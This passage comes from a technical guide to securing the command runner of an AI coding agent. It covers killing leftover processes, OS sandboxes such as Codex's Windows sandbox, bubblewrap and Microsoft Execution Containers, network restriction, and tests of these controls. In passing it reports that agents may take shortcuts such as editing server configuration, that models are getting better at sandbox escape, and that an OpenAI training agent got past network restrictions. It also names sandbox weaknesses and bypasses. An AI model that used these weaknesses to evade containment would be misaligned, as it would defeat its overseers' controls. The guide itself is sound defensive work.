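A parent-death signal acts sooner. It is a signal that a Linux process asks to receive when its parent dies, and the `--pdeathsig` option above requests it. Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_PDEATHSIG(2const)* lists several limits:

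- The kernel clears the setting for any child the process starts, so it doesn't protect the whole tree.
- The kernel also clears it when the process starts a program that gains privileges, such as sudo.
- "Parent" means the thread that started the process. If the harness launches commands from short-lived worker threads, a command may die while the harness is still running.
- If the parent is already dead when the process makes the request, no signal arrives.

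A PID namespace addresses the first limit. If the harness crashes, the signal set up by `setpriv` kills `unshare`, `--kill-child` ensures that process 1 in the namespace dies too, and the kernel then kills every other process in the namespace. The harness should launch commands from a thread that lasts as long as the harness does.

Linux 7.1 adds a flag, `CLONE_PIDFD_AUTOKILL`, that is closer to the Windows kill-on-close flag. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH v5 3/6] pidfd*, says it ties a new process to the handle its parent receives. The kernel sends SIGKILL to the process when the last reference to that handle closes, as it does if the parent crashes. A mirror of the kernel's history at Radix Linux dates the merge to 13 April 2026.

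Unlike a job object, the handle covers only one process, so a runner would use it for process 1 of a PID namespace. The flag avoids the problem with short-lived threads because it depends on an open handle. The design was controversial because a sudden kill could interrupt a privileged program. LWN, a news site about Linux development, reports that kernel developer Ted Ts'o suggested sending gentler signals first and expected security flaws even then. An ordinary account can use the flag only if the new process gives up the ability to gain privileges.

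### Finding orphans with a subreaper

A child subreaper is a Linux process that becomes the parent of its orphaned descendants. If the runner makes itself a subreaper, the detached server becomes the runner's child when the test program ends. Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2024) explains that the subreaper is notified when an orphan exits and can collect its exit code. The kernel doesn't end the orphan, so the runner has to.

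A runner can kill all its children, collect their exit codes and repeat until no new ones appear. This catches detached processes without special permissions, but a program may start copies of itself faster than the loop can kill them. A harness that runs several commands at once also can't match an orphan to its command unless it starts a small supervisor for each command and sets the attribute on that supervisor.

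### What a runner can do on macOS

Cgroups, PID namespaces, parent-death signals and subreapers are Linux features that macOS lacks. On a Mac, the runner can still use sessions and process groups, which are enough to end most test suites but not the detached server.

To handle a harness crash, the runner can start a supervisor outside the command's process group. The supervisor reads from a pipe whose other end only the harness holds. When the harness dies, the kernel closes that end, and the supervisor reads end-of-file and signals the command's group. As with a job handle, the command must not inherit the harness's end of the pipe.

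The most reliable way to catch detached processes is to give the agent a separate user account. A small program running under that account can call `kill` with the process number -1, which signals every other process it has permission to signal. Under the developer's own account, the same call would close everything the developer has open. An administrator has to create the separate account and let the runner start programs under it. The runner also has to run one command at a time, or cleaning up after one command will end the others.

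A weaker method doesn't need administrator rights. The runner gives each command a unique environment variable, then searches for processes that still have it after the command ends. The build server Jenkins finds leftover processes this way. A process can remove the variable, so the search is less reliable against hostile programs than careless ones. If the project also runs on Linux, the developer can instead run the agent's commands in a Linux virtual machine on the Mac and use a cgroup or PID namespace there.

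### Comparing the mechanisms

On Linux, the best default is a PID namespace whose first process dies with the harness, because the kernel then kills everything left in the namespace, even after a crash. A cgroup is the better choice where user namespaces are unavailable, and a runner that also needs memory limits can use both. As on Windows, none of these mechanisms stops processes that an outside service, such as Docker or systemd, starts for a command.

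A comment in docs.rs' *processkit 2.0.0* calls the kill-on-close job object the Windows analogue of `cgroup.kill` and `killpg`. All of them can end many processes at once, but they differ in what they catch and in what happens after a crash:

| Mechanism | Catches detached descendants | Ends them if the harness crashes | Privileges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process group (Linux, macOS) | No | No | None |
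| Cgroup with `cgroup.kill` (Linux) | Yes, unless they can move to another cgroup | No, but a restarted harness can | Write access to part of the cgroup tree |
| PID namespace (Linux) | Yes | Only if its first process dies with the harness | Administrator rights or a user namespace |
| Parent-death signal (Linux) | No | Only the process that requested it | None |
| `CLONE_PIDFD_AUTOKILL` (Linux 7.1) | No | Only the process tied to the handle | None, if the process gives up gaining privileges |
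| Child subreaper (Linux) | Yes, if the runner finds and ends them | No | None |
| Separate account (Linux, macOS) | Yes | No, only at the next cleanup | An administrator to set it up |
| Job object (Windows) | Yes, if the job forbids breakaway | Yes, with the kill-on-close flag | None |

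## Limiting files and network through the operating system

Suppose the runner started npm from a fixed path, without a shell and with a clean environment, and `npm test` finished in 30 seconds and left no process behind. Even with every control so far working, a test file that the agent had edited could still have read the developer's login keys, sent them to a server on the internet and overwritten documents outside the project during that run. App Control wouldn't have stopped it, because Node.js is an approved program.

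Windows, Linux and macOS already check each attempt to open a file against the permissions of the user's account. An operating-system sandbox adds stricter rules for one process and its descendants, so the rules for `npm test` also apply to cmd.exe, the test program and the detached server.

To steal data over the network, a program has to read the data and then send it, so blocking either step stops the theft. But if only the network is blocked, data can still leave through the harness, which passes a command's output to a model that usually runs on a provider's servers. If a test prints a password, the password leaves the laptop even though the test had no network connection of its own.

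### OpenAI's sandbox for Codex on Windows

In a May 2026 account of the work, Wiesen recalls that Codex had no sandbox on Windows when he joined its team in September 2025. The team wanted commands to read almost any file, write only inside the project's folder, and use the internet only with the user's permission. It considered three existing Windows features and rejected all of them.

AppContainer is Windows's built-in sandbox for applications. A program in an AppContainer starts with almost no access, and its developer declares in advance the access it needs. The isolation is strong, but Codex starts shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else a task requires, so OpenAI couldn't declare in advance what access it would need.

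Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Windows that disappears when the user closes it. It isolates software well and runs far more programs than AppContainer does. But Codex has to work on the developer's project with the tools already on the laptop, and somebody would have to set up both again inside the virtual machine. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

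Windows gives processes and files integrity levels, which are grades of trust such as low and medium. A low-integrity process can't write to a medium-integrity file, even if the account's permissions allow it. OpenAI could have run the agent's commands at the low level and marked the project folder as low too, but then every other low-integrity process on the laptop could also have written to the project.

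#### Limiting where commands can write

OpenAI built its own sandbox for Codex from smaller parts of Windows. One part is the security identifier (SID), the identity to which Windows attaches permissions. Every user and group has a SID, and a program can create a synthetic one that belongs to no real user. Codex creates a synthetic SID named `sandbox-write` and gives it permission to write in the project folder and any other folder the user has listed.

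Another part is the token, the object that records which account a process acts for and what rights it has. Codex starts each command with a write-restricted token, which contains an additional list of SIDs. Windows then allows a write only if the account has permission and at least one SID on the list has permission too. The list contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, the Windows group that covers all users. In OpenAI's first version, which ran commands under the developer's account, the two checks worked like this:

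| Location | The account may write | A SID on the list may write | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Yes | Yes, `sandbox-write` | Windows allows the write |
| `.git` inside the project | Yes | No | Windows refuses |
| The developer's documents | Yes | No | Windows refuses |
| A folder that Everyone may write to | Yes | Yes, Everyone | Windows allows the write |

OpenAI explicitly denies `sandbox-write` access to the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders. This adds the protection that the read-only git rule still needed, because a test can no longer change the repository's configuration. But `git commit` has to write to `.git`, so it fails inside the sandbox and needs approval to run outside it.

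The last row of the table describes a weakness. Codex warns the user about folders that the Everyone group can write to, and OpenAI advises removing that permission where possible.

#### Why proxy settings didn't block the network

OpenAI's first version avoided anything that required administrator rights, which ruled out Windows Firewall. Instead, Codex set environment variables that directed programs to connect through a proxy (an intermediary server) at an address where nothing was listening. It also put non-working substitutes for `ssh` and `scp`, two programs for reaching other computers, in a folder at the front of PATH.

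This stopped much ordinary traffic, but only from programs that followed the settings. A program could ignore the proxy variables, run the real `ssh` by its full path, or open a connection itself. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and notes that even well-meaning software with its own network code would have bypassed it.

A firewall blocks connections whether or not the program cooperates. OpenAI's difficulty was to write a rule that covered the agent's commands and nothing else:

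| What the firewall rule matches | Problem |
|---|---|
| `codex.exe` | The rule misses Git, Python and other programs that Codex starts |
| `python.exe` | The rule also blocks the developer's own use of Python |
| The developer's account | The rule blocks everything the developer runs |
| A port, such as 443 for secure websites | Commands can still connect through other ports |
| The synthetic SID in the restricted token | Windows Firewall can't match it |

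#### Separate accounts for the agent's commands

Windows Firewall rules can apply to a specific user account, so OpenAI runs the agent's commands under separate accounts. The current version of the sandbox creates two local users, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, and a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing connections from the offline one. Creating the users and the rule requires administrator rights, so OpenAI calls this version the elevated sandbox. The version that doesn't need these rights remains available as the unelevated sandbox.

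The write-restricted token stays in place, but now it belongs to a sandbox account. Windows wouldn't let codex.exe, running as the developer, reliably start a command with another account's restricted token. OpenAI therefore put a small program in between:

```
codex.exe                       developer's account
└── codex-command-runner.exe    sandbox account
    └── the command             sandbox account, write-restricted token
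```

The program in the middle already runs under the sandbox account, so it can restrict its own token and start the command with the restricted token. A developer who copies this design should check that the command is still in the runner's job object.

#### What the agent can still read

By default, one Windows user can't read another's profile folder, so many commands would have failed under the new sandbox accounts. OpenAI wanted commands to be able to read whatever the developer can, so the set-up program grants those accounts read access to the developer's profile, the Windows folder, both Program Files folders and ProgramData. This can take a long time, so it does it in the background.

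The sandbox therefore restricts writes and network access but deliberately allows most reads, so a test can still open most of the developer's private documents. The firewall stops the test from uploading them, but the test can print their contents for the model or copy them into a project file that the developer later publishes.

A stricter rule seems better for a laptop with valuable secrets. The developer can give the agent's account read access only to the project and the installed tools, and add other folders when something fails. That takes more work, particularly for tools installed in the developer's profile.

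### Four mechanisms on Linux and macOS

Bubblewrap, a small Linux program with the command name `bwrap`, builds a new view of the file system for each command. The view starts out empty, and the runner adds the folders the command needs, each either read-only or writable. To run a project's tests, a runner on a typical 64-bit Linux machine could use this argument list:

```
/usr/bin/bwrap  --unshare-all  --die-with-parent
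--ro-bind  /usr  /usr
--symlink  usr/bin  /bin
--symlink  usr/lib  /lib
--symlink  usr/lib64  /lib64
--ro-bind  /etc/hosts  /etc/hosts
--proc  /proc  --dev  /dev  --tmpfs  /tmp
--bind  /home/dev/shop  /home/dev/shop
--ro-bind  /home/dev/shop/.git  /home/dev/shop/.git
--chdir  /home/dev/shop
/usr/bin/node  --test
```

`--ro-bind` adds a folder or file as read-only, and `--bind` adds one as writable. The project is writable except for `.git`. The rest of the developer's home folder isn't in the sandbox, so the tests can't open the login keys, even by their full path. `--unshare-all` cuts off the outside network but leaves the sandbox a private loopback interface, so the tests can still reach a server that they start. They need `/etc/hosts` to look up the name `localhost`. `--unshare-all` also creates a PID namespace, and `--die-with-parent` ends the processes in it when `bwrap` ends.

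Landlock restricts file access without changing the file system. A process gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations it may perform in each, and the kernel then blocks all other access of those kinds by that process and its descendants. They can tighten the rules later but not loosen them. Newer kernels can also limit TCP connections by port, but not by the other computer's address.

Seccomp filters system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel. A filter can refuse every request to create a network connection, for example. It can't distinguish a project file from a private key, because it checks only the numbers in a request and can't read the file path, so developers usually combine it with Landlock or bubblewrap.

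Seatbelt is the sandbox built into macOS. The harness writes a profile, a set of rules for files, network access and other resources, and the kernel enforces it on the command and its descendants. Codex generates its profile as needed, so changing the rules is easy, whereas a similar change on Windows can mean rewriting the permissions on many files. Apple has deprecated the command that loads these profiles, so relying on it is a risk.

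Codex has changed its sandbox on Linux. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) lists Landlock and seccomp, but according to OpenAI's Windows documentation, Codex moved to bubblewrap in version 0.115. Codex uses the first `bwrap` it finds on PATH, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. A command runner should use a fixed path instead, since a fake `bwrap` could start the command with no limits.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

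OpenAI had to assemble its Windows sandbox from parts because Windows had nothing suitable. Microsoft released an early preview of an alternative, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), in June 2026. A harness describes what a command may use, and MXC translates the description into settings for whichever kind of sandbox the harness has chosen. For `npm test`, the main rules in the June format could be:

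```
readonlyPaths     C:\Program Files\nodejs
readwritePaths    C:\work\shop
                  C:\agent\temp
allowOutbound     false
timeoutMs         120000
```

Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (MXC), gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent needs to change the site's code and read the live server's configuration, but it might edit that configuration as a shortcut. With MXC, the developer can make the configuration read-only, and the agent can't grant itself more access because the rules are outside its control.

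MXC has four kinds of container, which the French technology site Clubic and its Italian counterpart IlSoftware.it describe:

| Container | How it separates the command | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Process | AppContainer on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Tests and generated code that need to start quickly |
| Session | A separate Windows account and session, with its own desktop and clipboard | Long tasks and programs with windows |
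| Linux | A container in the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs on Windows | Projects that need Linux tools |
| Micro-virtual-machine (experimental) | A small virtual machine, which the processor helps to isolate | Untrusted code and sensitive data |

#### Process containers

On Windows, process containers use AppContainer, the feature that OpenAI had rejected. MXC makes it easier to use by taking a separate list of files for each command. Holmwood, who examined the source code in June, found that MXC could also attach firewall rules to the AppContainer's own identity. The rules would then cover one sandboxed command without a separate account, which is an advantage over OpenAI's restricted tokens. At that time, Microsoft listed filtering by host as not yet supported on Windows.

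Holmwood also found that file protection depended on the version of Windows. MXC used a new Windows function, if available, to set up the whole sandbox in one call. Otherwise, an ordinary build changed the permissions on the developer's real files and restored them afterwards. MXC recorded each change so it could clean up after a crash. OpenAI's design requires the same kind of upkeep.

A process container can conflict with process-tree control because MXC uses a job object with user-interface restrictions, and Windows can't nest job objects that have them. A developer should check that the command still starts inside the runner's own job.

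#### Session and Linux containers

In a session container, Windows creates a new account for the agent, and the harness shares individual folders with it. The agent's account cannot access the developer's profile or secrets that Windows encrypts for the developer's account. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that the separate desktop also stops a program from imitating the developer's windows or sending them false keystrokes.

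Sharing a folder too high in the directory tree would undo the separation, because the permission extends to everything inside it. In June, MXC silently dropped requests to share a whole drive, the Windows folder and a few others. Holmwood quotes a code comment that calls this filter an "emergency mitigation". The filter compared paths as text, so a different spelling of the same folder's path could get past it. The comment says the proper fix belongs in Windows.

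Linux containers suit developers who would otherwise have to find Windows versions of their tools. Microsoft made WSL containers generally available in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026). Administrators can turn them off or restrict which registries they download images from. An image is the packaged set of files a container starts from. Microsoft's security software can also link file and network activity in a container to the Windows computer running it.

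#### Virtual machines

A process container shares the Windows kernel with everything else on the laptop, so a program that exploits a flaw in the kernel may escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so to escape, a program has to break through the hypervisor, the much smaller layer that separates virtual machines from the computer they run on. Microsoft gave this difference as a reason for adding micro-virtual-machines, citing research in which language models were getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

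Some products run agents in full virtual machines. Holmwood reports that Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs in a local Linux virtual machine with seccomp and a list of permitted network destinations. Microsoft offers cloud computers for agents, which keep the agent off the developer's machine.

A virtual machine protects only what stays outside it. If the developer shares the project folder as writable, the agent can still delete the project. Giving the agent a copy and reviewing its changes before merging them is safer, but OpenAI decided against Windows Sandbox because of this extra work.

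### Finding out which files a command needs

AppContainer's old difficulty remains, because the developer still has to know what `npm test` uses. MXC has three modes to help with this:

| Mode | Access outside the rules | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Blocked | None |
| Learning | Blocked | Lists each refused attempt |
| Permissive | Allowed, if Windows's other protections permit it | Lists each attempt that enforcement would block |

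Permissive mode works much like the audit mode of App Control. It can produce a nearly complete list in one run, but it gives no protection during that run, so the developer should use it only with a trusted project. Learning mode is still the better choice for unfamiliar code, although a program often stops at the first file it can't open and the developer may have to run it several times. According to Clubic, only process containers on Windows produce these reports.

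As with the command log, the developer has to judge each entry, because the report also lists the folder of login keys if a test tries to open it.

### The preview warning and the October release

In June, Microsoft warned in the project's README that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". It also acknowledged that some of the rules MXC generated were too permissive. On Windows, the preview couldn't yet deny access to a particular path, such as a folder of keys inside a permitted folder.

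Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October 2026 and declared MXC generally available the next day. Current versions can deny paths on Windows. On Linux and macOS, they also block all outgoing traffic that doesn't pass through the specified proxy, so a program that ignores the proxy setting can't connect to anything. This fixes the weakness in OpenAI's first design.

Removing a warning doesn't show that the containers withstand attack. Holmwood's analysis predates the release and explicitly covers how the isolation works, not whether it can be broken. GitHub, whose Copilot agent uses MXC, describes that sandbox as lighter isolation than a virtual machine. A process container seems reasonable protection against mistakes and ordinary prompt injection, but a virtual machine seems more suitable for code that may be hostile.

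A harness has to use MXC explicitly, and MXC protects only the parts that the harness places inside it. According to Clubic, Codex and GitHub Copilot already support MXC, while support in Claude Code is still to come. IlSoftware.it reports that on Windows 11 24H2, process containers need at least build 26100.9278 and session containers at least build 26100.9550. A runner should check the build number when it starts.

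Organisations can also set rules that an agent's developer didn't choose. In November 2026, Nair reported in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* that Microsoft was introducing such rules through Intune, its service for managing company computers.

### Set-up cost and broken tools

The stronger options demand more work or break more tools:

| Option | Set-up | What tends to fail | Protection |
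|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, unelevated | No administrator needed | Writes outside the project | Limits writes; network limits are only advisory |
| Codex, elevated | An administrator approves accounts and firewall rules | The same writes, and anything that needs the internet | Limits writes and the network, but hardly limits reading |
| Bubblewrap | A package and sometimes a system setting | Tools whose folders the developer left out | Limits reading, writes and the network |
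| MXC process container | A recent Windows 11 and a list of rules | Tools whose folders the rules omit | Limits reading, writes and the network, as far as the rules do |
| Virtual machine | A second system with its own tools | Anything that depends on the developer's own set-up | Also withstands most flaws in the laptop's kernel |

Company laptops are often the hardest case, because an organisation may forbid new local accounts or firewall changes, or deny the sandbox accounts the right to log on. If the elevated set-up fails, Codex can switch to the unelevated sandbox. OpenAI considers this a useful fallback, and it is better than full access, but its network limits fail against the kind of program that a developer most wants to keep offline. In this mode, a runner should at least warn the developer that protection is weaker, and it should refuse to run code from an unfamiliar repository.

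On Ubuntu 24.04, which restricts user namespaces, an administrator may have to load a profile for bubblewrap. Turning off the restriction for the whole computer also works, but it removes a protection from every other program, so OpenAI recommends the profile.

A working sandbox will make some legitimate commands fail. `npm install` can't download packages without internet access, and a tool that keeps its cache in the developer's home folder can't write there. The developer can usually fix such problems by setting up a separate cache or making one more folder readable, which Codex allows for the current session. Codex's rules for running chosen commands outside the sandbox need more care, because a rule for `npm test` would remove protection from the command that needs it most.

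One benefit of setting up a sandbox is fewer interruptions. The agent can edit and test inside it without asking, so the developer has to decide only about commands that need to go beyond it. For a project where the agent runs tests many times a day, this is well worth an afternoon of set-up.

### Opening the network a little

Some tasks need a network connection. For `npm install`, the developer can run a proxy outside the sandbox that allows connections only to the package registry. The operating system must block all direct connections, or a program could bypass the proxy.

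Even then, an agent that can reach an approved code-hosting site to download a library can probably also upload data there, so the proxy should restrict the kinds of request as well as the address. Name lookups need restricting too, because a program can send data out in the name it looks up. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in one of its training runs had got past restrictions on its network access.

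The safest arrangement is to install packages in a sandbox that has network access but no secrets, then run the tests in another sandbox that has no network access.

### Harm inside the permitted area

A sandbox can't protect files that the agent needs to change. The agent can delete the source code, so the developer should keep a copy where the agent's account can't write, such as a remote repository.

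If the agent adds harmful code to the project, the sandbox contains it during the tests, but the same code runs with the developer's full permissions when the developer later starts the application from an ordinary terminal. Protecting `.git` prevents the agent from planting hooks, but package.json, build scripts and the source code have to remain writable. The developer should therefore review the changes before running the project outside the sandbox, or keep running it inside.

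## Testing the command runner before relying on it

A command runner usually seems to work normally even when one of its controls is broken. If the runner fails to put npm in a job object, or the sandbox doesn't apply its rules, `npm test` still passes and the agent carries on. A developer therefore needs tests that fail when a control is missing.

### Harmless test programs

Three small programs are enough for most of the tests. `marker` only creates a file called `ran.txt`, which shows that it ran. `holder` imitates a leftover server by occupying a network port and keeping a file open:

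```
started = psutil.Process().create_time()
server  = socket.create_server(("127.0.0.1", 0))
port    = server.getsockname()[1]
held    = open("held.txt", "w")
Path("holder.json").write_text(dumps([os.getpid(), started, port]))
sleep(300)
```

`starter` launches `holder` as a detached process and then exits. Because `holder` stops by itself after five minutes, a failed test leaves nothing running for long.

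None of these programs does any damage, so the developer can run them on the laptop with the agent's real settings. A clean virtual machine wouldn't reveal a fault in the laptop's PATH or folder permissions.

The tests should send tool calls to the harness instead of calling the runner's functions directly. OpenAI's *Avoid hang when tool's process spawns grandchild that shares stderr/stdout (#6575)* includes a test that replaces the model with a stand-in server, which returns a prepared tool call. The command then follows the same code path as one requested by a real model, and the result doesn't depend on a model's output.

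### The test table

These tests use a 1-second time limit. With the grace period and clean-up times from the earlier sketches, a call on Windows should take at most 1 + 5 + 2 + 2 = 10 seconds. Rows that run a test program need a temporary allowlist entry.

| Action | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Request `marker` without an allowlist entry | The runner refuses and logs the request | `ran.txt` exists |
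| Copy `marker` into the project folder as `git.exe`, then request the git status | Output from the real git | `ran.txt` exists |
| Read a file named `notes;date` (on Windows, `notes&ver`) | The file's contents | A date or version number, or an error about a missing file |
| Add a batch file that starts `marker` to the allowlist | The runner rejects the entry | The runner accepts it |
| Run a program that reads a line of input | The program finds no input and exits at once | It runs until the timeout |
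| Run a program that prints forever | It ends at the limit, with output up to the cap | The harness's memory keeps growing |
| Request a timeout of 0 | The runner refuses | The command starts |
| Run `starter` | A prompt result that lists one leftover process, now ended | `holder` survives, or the call lasts until the timeout |
| Run a version of `starter` that waits instead of exiting | A timeout result within 10 seconds | A later result, or `holder` survives |
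| Kill the harness by force while `holder` runs | `holder` ends within 5 seconds | `holder` survives |
| Empty the allowlist, then request `git status` | The runner refuses | The command starts |
| In the sandbox, write outside the project and contact a test server | Both attempts fail | The file exists, or the server records a connection |
| Repeat the network attempt with an empty list of permitted sites | The attempt fails | The server records a connection |
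| Put a dummy password in the harness's environment, then have a command print its own variables | The password is absent | The password appears |

The row with an empty list of sites is based on a real fault. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, Anthropic's sandbox tool didn't properly enforce its network limits when the policy named no allowed domains. A developer who wanted to block every site could have ended up with an open network. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16.

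Even if the runner passes the test in the last row, a command running under the harness's account may still be able to read the harness's own environment through the operating system, Pydantic warns, for example through Linux's `/proc` folder. A separate account or a sandbox that hides other processes prevents this access.

A test of the harness crash has to run the harness as a separate process and kill it without letting its clean-up code run. R Project (2026) publishes a test of this kind for processx, a package that starts programs from the R language. The test starts a parent process, which launches a program that sleeps for 100 seconds and records its process ID. The test then sends SIGKILL to the parent and checks that the sleeping program ends too. It runs only on Linux, because it tests the parent-death signal.

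Before trusting a passing test, the developer should switch off the control it covers once and confirm that the test fails. The developers of OpenAI's toolkit for building agents did much the same after finding a clean-up fault. According to their pull request on GitHub, the two tests they added failed on the old code and passed with the fix.

### Counting what survived

After a forced stop, the test reads the three values that `holder` recorded and looks for the process, the port and the file:

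```
def left_over(pid, started, port):
    found = []
    try:
        p = psutil.Process(pid)
        if abs(p.create_time() - started) < 1 and p.status() != "zombie":
            found.append("process")
    except psutil.NoSuchProcess:
        pass
    with socket.socket() as s:
        s.settimeout(0.5)
        if s.connect_ex(("127.0.0.1", port)) == 0:
            found.append("port")
    try:
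        Path("held.txt").unlink(missing_ok=True)
    except PermissionError:
        found.append("file")
    return found
```

Comparing a process's start time as well as its ID keeps a test from mistaking a new process for an old one whose ID was reused. A zombie is a process on Linux or macOS that has ended but whose parent hasn't yet collected its exit code. Trying to delete a file to check whether another program still has it open works only on Windows, where such a deletion normally fails. Linux and macOS allow the deletion, so a test there has to list open files with a tool such as `lsof`.

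The test shouldn't rely on the job object's count, because that count can't include a process that never joined the job. In the late-assignment fault, for example, the job is empty while the tests are still running.

In a PID namespace, the PID that `holder` records is valid only inside the namespace, so the test can instead search for processes that carry a unique environment variable, as Jenkins does. The runner must include that variable in the clean environment it builds. The r-lib package ps offers the same search for R programs.

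Processes take a moment to disappear because the Unix `kill` call only posts a signal (jmmv.dev, 2019). A test in Codex used to fail at random because it looked for the process immediately. It now checks every 50 milliseconds for up to half a second, according to OpenAI's *fix(raw-exec-process-group): improve test reliability (#434)*. The Rust library processkit allows its Windows test about 5 seconds. The longer limit seems better for a busy laptop, as long as the test also records how long the clean-up took.

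processkit's test also confirms that the grandchild is running before it closes the job. Otherwise a test in which `holder` never started would count as a success. On Windows, the file of a program that the runner has just killed may stay locked briefly, perhaps because the antivirus software is scanning it. processkit therefore tries up to 20 times to start the same program again, waiting a tenth of a second between attempts.

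### What published tests cover

Developers test killing a process and its descendants more than any other part of a command runner. processkit has a Windows test in which a parent starts a detached grandchild and exits, and tokio-process-tools, another Rust library, checks that a kill reaches a detached grandchild. The ps package can add a check to every test in an R project. By default, the check waits a second for processes to quit, then fails the test if any are left. According to the package's r-lib documentation, it also looks for open files and network connections.

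But a test suite may pass without testing any of this. processkit's tests of real processes also cover cancellation, output capture, resource limits and races between processes, but according to a note at docs.rs, an ordinary test run skips them, so a developer has to request them explicitly.

The Codex test with the stand-in server gives a command a limit of 200 milliseconds, and the command starts a detached grandchild process that holds the output open. The test checks only that Codex reports a timeout in less than 9 seconds. It doesn't check whether Codex ended the grandchild, which the test itself kills afterwards, and it doesn't run on Windows.

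Testing the command runner guards against a serious fault. In *Kill shell tool process groups on timeout (#5258)*, King describes how running the development server of Next.js, a web framework, left Codex stuck until a person stepped in. A separate pull request on GitHub addressed a similar fault in Codex's second way of launching commands. The developer should therefore run every test in the table once for ordinary commands and again for background jobs or any other launch method.

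Sandbox tests vary even more in what they prove. git.secluded.site's *Add sandbox integration and unit tests* tests the terminal in the code editor Zed by starting real processes and checking what Seatbelt or Landlock blocks. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, publishes standard sandbox tests that write, edit, search and transfer files. These show that an agent can work in the sandbox, but a sandbox that blocked nothing could also pass them.

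No published suite can test a developer's own allowlist, so the first four rows of the table always need local tests.

### How many forced timeouts are enough

A single successful timeout says little about a fault that appears once in a hundred runs. Suppose the runner leaves a survivor in a fraction *p* of forced timeouts. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no survivors in 300 of them is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

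```
(1 - p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
```

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of runs. Getting the bound down to 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 runs without a survivor:

| Forced timeouts | Upper bound with no survivors | Upper bound with one survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

If an agent hits five timeouts a day, a 1% failure rate leaves a process running about every 20 days, and a 0.1% rate leaves one about every 200 days. A test program that ignores the request to stop takes about 6 seconds per run, so 300 runs take half an hour and 3,000 take five hours. For a laptop, 300 runs is a sensible start, and the longer test can run overnight.

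If a process survives, the developer should find the cause before calculating anything. After a fix, the count starts again at zero, because the earlier runs tested a different version of the runner.

Independent runs are hard to achieve. Three hundred consecutive runs on an idle laptop are nearly identical, and they may never trigger a fault that needs a busy processor. The developer should vary the time limit at random, so that the runner kills the program at different points in its start-up, and run some of the tests during a large build. Even then, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the test.

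The calculation doesn't apply to an adversary, because it assumes that failures occur by chance, while an attacker looks for an input that always causes one. A runner could pass 3,000 timeouts with `holder` and still miss every program that a hostile script starts through a Windows service. More runs of `holder` wouldn't change this.

### The cost to useful work

A runner that refuses everything would pass most of the tests in the table. To find out how much legitimate work the rules block, the developer can replay the command log from the trial period. The first replay sends each command to the allowlist check without running it, so it takes seconds and changes nothing. The commands should come from a different week than the ones the rules were written to fit. The developer also has to remove any command the agent shouldn't have requested.

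A command that passes the allowlist check may still fail in the sandbox. Google advises testing a sandboxed program with the arguments and input files it will get in production. For `npm test`, the developer can run the logged command on a copy of the project, once outside the sandbox and once inside, and compare the results. If the results differ, the learning mode of Microsoft Execution Containers can show which files the sandbox blocked access to.

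Suppose the rules block 40 of 1,000 legitimate commands. That is only 4%, but an agent may run 50 commands in a session. If each block is independent of the others, the chance of a session with no interruption is:

```
(1 - 40/1000)^50 = 0.96^50 = 0.13
```

About one session in eight would run without a block, and the average session would have two blocks. For half of sessions to run without a block, the block rate would have to fall to about 1.4% of commands. At the 0.91% rate that CARE reached on its main test, about 63% of sessions would run without a block.

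In practice, blocks come in clusters. All 40 might come from a few sessions where the agent was installing packages, leaving most sessions with none. So the developer should also calculate the share of logged sessions that would have had no block, which doesn't require assuming that blocks occur independently.

Sorting the blocked commands by cause often reveals an easy improvement. If 30 of the 40 were the same harmless search with an option that the wrapper lacks, adding one field to the wrapper would reduce the rate to 1% and raise the chance of an uninterrupted session to about 61%. This is worth doing because frequent interruptions make users more likely to give the agent full access.

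### What to log for each command

The trial log recorded what the agent asked for. Once the runner is in use, the log also has to show which controls applied and whether the clean-up worked. An entry for the example could look like this:

```
request       4817, npm_test, no fields from the model
decision      allowed by rule npm_test, version 12
program       C:\Program Files\nodejs\node.exe, with its hash
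arguments     npm-cli.js (full path), test
folder        C:\work\shop
environment   names only: SystemRoot, ComSpec, PATH, ...
process       4100, started 14:02:11, limit 120 s
containment   job object, sandbox rules version 3
outcome       finished after 31 s, exit code 0
output        18,220 characters, 10,000 returned to the model
clean-up      ended node.exe (4400); none left after 0.1 s
versions      runner 1.8, Windows build number
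```

processkit's tests note that a program killed through its job on Windows can report exit code 0, which is one more reason to record the outcome separately. The start time matters for clean-up as well as for investigation, since the fault in OpenAI's toolkit could have led it to send a kill signal to an unrelated group of processes that had received a reused number.

The runner should write the first part of the log entry before it starts the program and the rest afterwards. If the harness crashes, the unfinished entry shows which command was running, and the restarted harness can check whether any of that command's processes are still running. Arguments can contain passwords, so the runner should remove the values of fields that the developer has marked as secret. It should also write the log where the agent's account can't change it.

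Any log entry showing a process still running after clean-up should alert the developer. The other logged timeouts also test the clean-up under real conditions, but they reveal only the surviving processes that the runner can find.

### When to run the tests again

A passing test applies to one combination of rules, tools and operating system. These changes call for a new run:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
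|---|---|
| New or wider allowlist entry | The first four rows and the file-name test for that entry, then the replay |
| Update to git, npm or another permitted tool | Every entry for that tool, including its fixed options, and the rows with `starter` |
| Update to Python, Node.js or a process library | The whole table and 300 forced timeouts |
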